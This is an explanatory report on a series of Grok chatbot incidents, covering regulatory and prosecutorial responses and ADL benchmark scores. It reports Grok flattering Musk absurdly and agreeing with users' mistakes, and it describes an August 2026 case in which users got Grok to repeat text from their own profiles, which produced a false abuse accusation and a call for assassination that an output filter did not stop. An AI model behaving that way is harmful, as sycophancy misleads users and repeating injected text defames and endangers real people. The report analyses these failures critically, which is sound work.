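On 20 November, X users noticed that Grok would rank Musk above almost anyone at almost anything. Its responses described him as fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and able to beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* listed sillier examples, including a claim that Musk would have built a more resilient Soviet state and several claims about sex and bodily waste.

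Musk wrote that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to make a model misbehave. Some users were plainly doing this, such as those who asked who would win an eating contest involving excrement. But asking whether Musk or LeBron James is fitter isn't adversarial, and a chatbot with ordinary judgement would pick James, the professional athlete.

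As in July, Musk explained what users did but not why Grok complied. Asking Grok the same questions about another billionaire could show whether it was too flattering in general or whether something in its prompt, searches or training favoured Musk. xAI's July 2025 edit told Grok 4 not to adopt Musk's opinions, which is different from telling it to assess Musk sensibly.

Some evidence suggests that the training was to blame. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November and reported that it agreed with users' mistaken suggestions more than twice as often as Grok 4. An early review in Gizmodo called the new model more "eager to please", and Musk had described Grok in almost the same words after the Hitler posts. The Auschwitz reply appeared on the day of the release. This evidence is inconclusive because it is unclear which model wrote either set of replies, and xAI had been quietly testing Grok 4.1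 on some users since the start of the month.

Many of the replies about Musk soon disappeared from X. PC Gamer already described the behaviour as temporary in its headline, so xAI had presumably changed something, but Musk did not specify the change in his post.

### Text copied from user profiles in August 2026

On Tuesday 11 August 2026, Grok posted a baseless accusation that Musk watched child sexual abuse material. Another of its messages called for his assassination. Users had discovered that they could get the bot to repeat text from their own X profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026).

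This time the explanation came from the chatbot, which answered users' questions about its posts by blaming what IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) calls a "prompt-injection glitch". Prompt injection is hijacking by outside text, which xAI had admitted was a problem in its earlier models. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, summarising a report by Futurism, adds that Grok described the accusation as a system error with no evidence behind it. The summary mentions no statement or fix from xAI.

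Grok's accounts of itself are usually poor evidence, but this one has better support than most because anyone who saw the posts could compare them with the profiles. "Injection" may make the fault sound more sophisticated than it was, since a bot that repeats text when a user openly asks it to is close to simply following an instruction.

In either case, the filter that xAI announced on 8 July 2025 should have caught the result. A filter that checks finished posts can block one regardless of where its words came from, and a call to kill a named person is one of the easiest cases to catch. Either xAI's filter did not cover threats, or it was not working properly.

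Given whom these posts targeted, nobody at xAI could have wanted them, so a political slant in Grok's prompts or training is an unlikely cause. The more likely cause is a weakness xAI described in July 2025, when it said Grok had been "susceptible to existing X user posts". xAI attributed that weakness to the deprecated instructions, but those had been gone for 13 months by the time of these posts. In September 2025, Grok also wrongly identified a Canadian man as the killer of the activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim from a fake X account that impersonated a television station. Grok therefore continued to repeat material from X after xAI had replaced both the prompt and the model.

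A smaller fault followed on 19 August, when some users of Grok's website began receiving paragraphs of nonsense. Сизов reports that the Grok account on X called it a rare, temporary failure and advised people to start a new chat, while xAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for comment. The Grok account also linked to a status page that showed every service working normally. Users learned very little about the cause from this. xAI's July 2025 statement had large gaps, but it gave times, the text of the instructions and a proposed mechanism that outsiders could dispute.

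### Comparisons with other chatbots

Other companies' chatbots also repeat falsehoods and flatter people, so these incidents alone do not show that Grok is unusual. The largest comparison is *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025. They used survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, documents to summarise and images to interpret. The 37 topics covered traditional claims about Jews, hostility to Zionism, and extremism. Both people and AI systems graded the answers.

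Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* reported, and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the rest:

| Model | ADL score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

Grok was the worst of the six models, but Meta's Llama was closer to Grok than to ChatGPT.

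The ADL scored models on whether they recognised and countered harmful claims, not on how many antisemitic posts they produced, so a model can score badly by answering politely without objecting. That is roughly what one would expect from Grok, since xAI instructed its tutors to mark it down for moralising or preaching. Swindle's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* describes the overall score as a combination of several forms of testing. The score also depends on the ADL's judgement of when hostility to Zionism becomes antisemitic, and people who draw that line elsewhere would mark some answers differently.

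The ADL began its tests after xAI had deleted the July instructions, so those instructions cannot explain Grok's low score, which must have come from its current prompt, its training or both. Across all six models, the worst results came from document summaries, which sometimes set out arguments for a hateful theory without any warning. Summarizing was the task most like the reply bot's, because both start from text that somebody else has written.

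In March 2026, during the war with Iran, ADL researchers put eight questions about Iran, Israel and Jews to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and collected 800 answers. All four rejected antisemitic ideas less firmly in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. Nearly every English answer acknowledged that Iran spreads antisemitism, while the Persian ones tended to be vague. One fault seems characteristic of Grok, which cited X users as sources, including a Star Trek fan account and one that appeared to be impersonating the Ayatollah.

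Poor performance outside English would fit some of the earlier incidents, since Grok's worst week began with posts in Polish and its Holocaust denial in November was in French. But most of the Hitler posts were in English, and the Persian results suggest that the whole industry shares the problem.

Other evidence suggests that Grok has improved. In Timoneda's July 2026 tests, Grok condemned Nazism as firmly as five other systems did when users expressed sympathy for Nazism. xAI reports that Grok 4.5 very rarely agrees with users' factual mistakes. These tests differ too much from the ADL's to compare directly, and Timoneda's did not put Grok in a hostile thread. If the improvement is real, it came while xAI was relying less on prompts and more on training, a shift that would be odd if prompts had been the whole problem.

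### What officials examined

Governments reacted quickly to Grok's posts, but most did not need to establish what had caused them. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content and ordered the removal of 50 posts. It could judge whether a post insulted the president without knowing whether a prompt or the neural network was to blame. Poland referred xAI to the European Commission. The Associated Press reported that by November the Commission was in contact with X about Grok and was calling some of its output "appalling", without offering a view on xAI's explanation.

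The members of Congress who wrote to Musk came closer, because they asked about training data and testing before release, but a company does not have to answer a letter from individual members.

xAI lost a planned partnership with the US government because of the "MechaHitler" posts, according to 404 Media. But in the same month xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and in August 2026 the department added Grok to the AI platform that its staff use. An agency that buys a model can supply its own prompt and keep X threads out of the context, so it could accept xAI's account of July and still worry about the model, or doubt the account and not worry about the model. These decisions are poor evidence of what officials believed caused the posts.

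Former employees may know whether xAI kept its promises. Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI, alleges that the company neglected safety, but this is one side of a dispute over a dismissal. Сизов, citing a May 2026 report by The Information, writes that xAI had lost most of its founding team and at least 50 researchers and engineers. Those departures would have made monitoring Grok harder, but they do not show that anyone stopped doing it.

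The French authorities have gone furthest. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms when Grok posted the Auschwitz reply, and they added the reply to the case that week. Denying Nazi crimes is an offence in France, which gave them a direct reason to ask who or what had produced the text. They told the Associated Press that "the functioning of the AI will be examined". Several ministers reported the posts as "manifestly illicit", and two rights groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and SOS Racisme, filed a criminal complaint.

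The case has since grown to include sexual deepfakes and suspected complicity in distributing images of child abuse. In February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices with support from the European police agency Europol (Associated Press, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*). Prosecutors summoned X employees as witnesses for the week of 20 April, DW reported. They also summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear.

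On 7 May, the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, a step that comes before any decision about a trial, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had dismissed the original inquiry in July 2025 as "politically motivated". Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, argued in a book due out in September for placing Musk under formal investigation. Musk's supporters may feel that this bears out his claim.

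The judges do not have to accept either the prosecutors' view or xAI's. They can demand internal records, although getting them from an American company may require help from US authorities. The useful records for the Auschwitz reply would be the thread, the search results, the full prompt and the model version.
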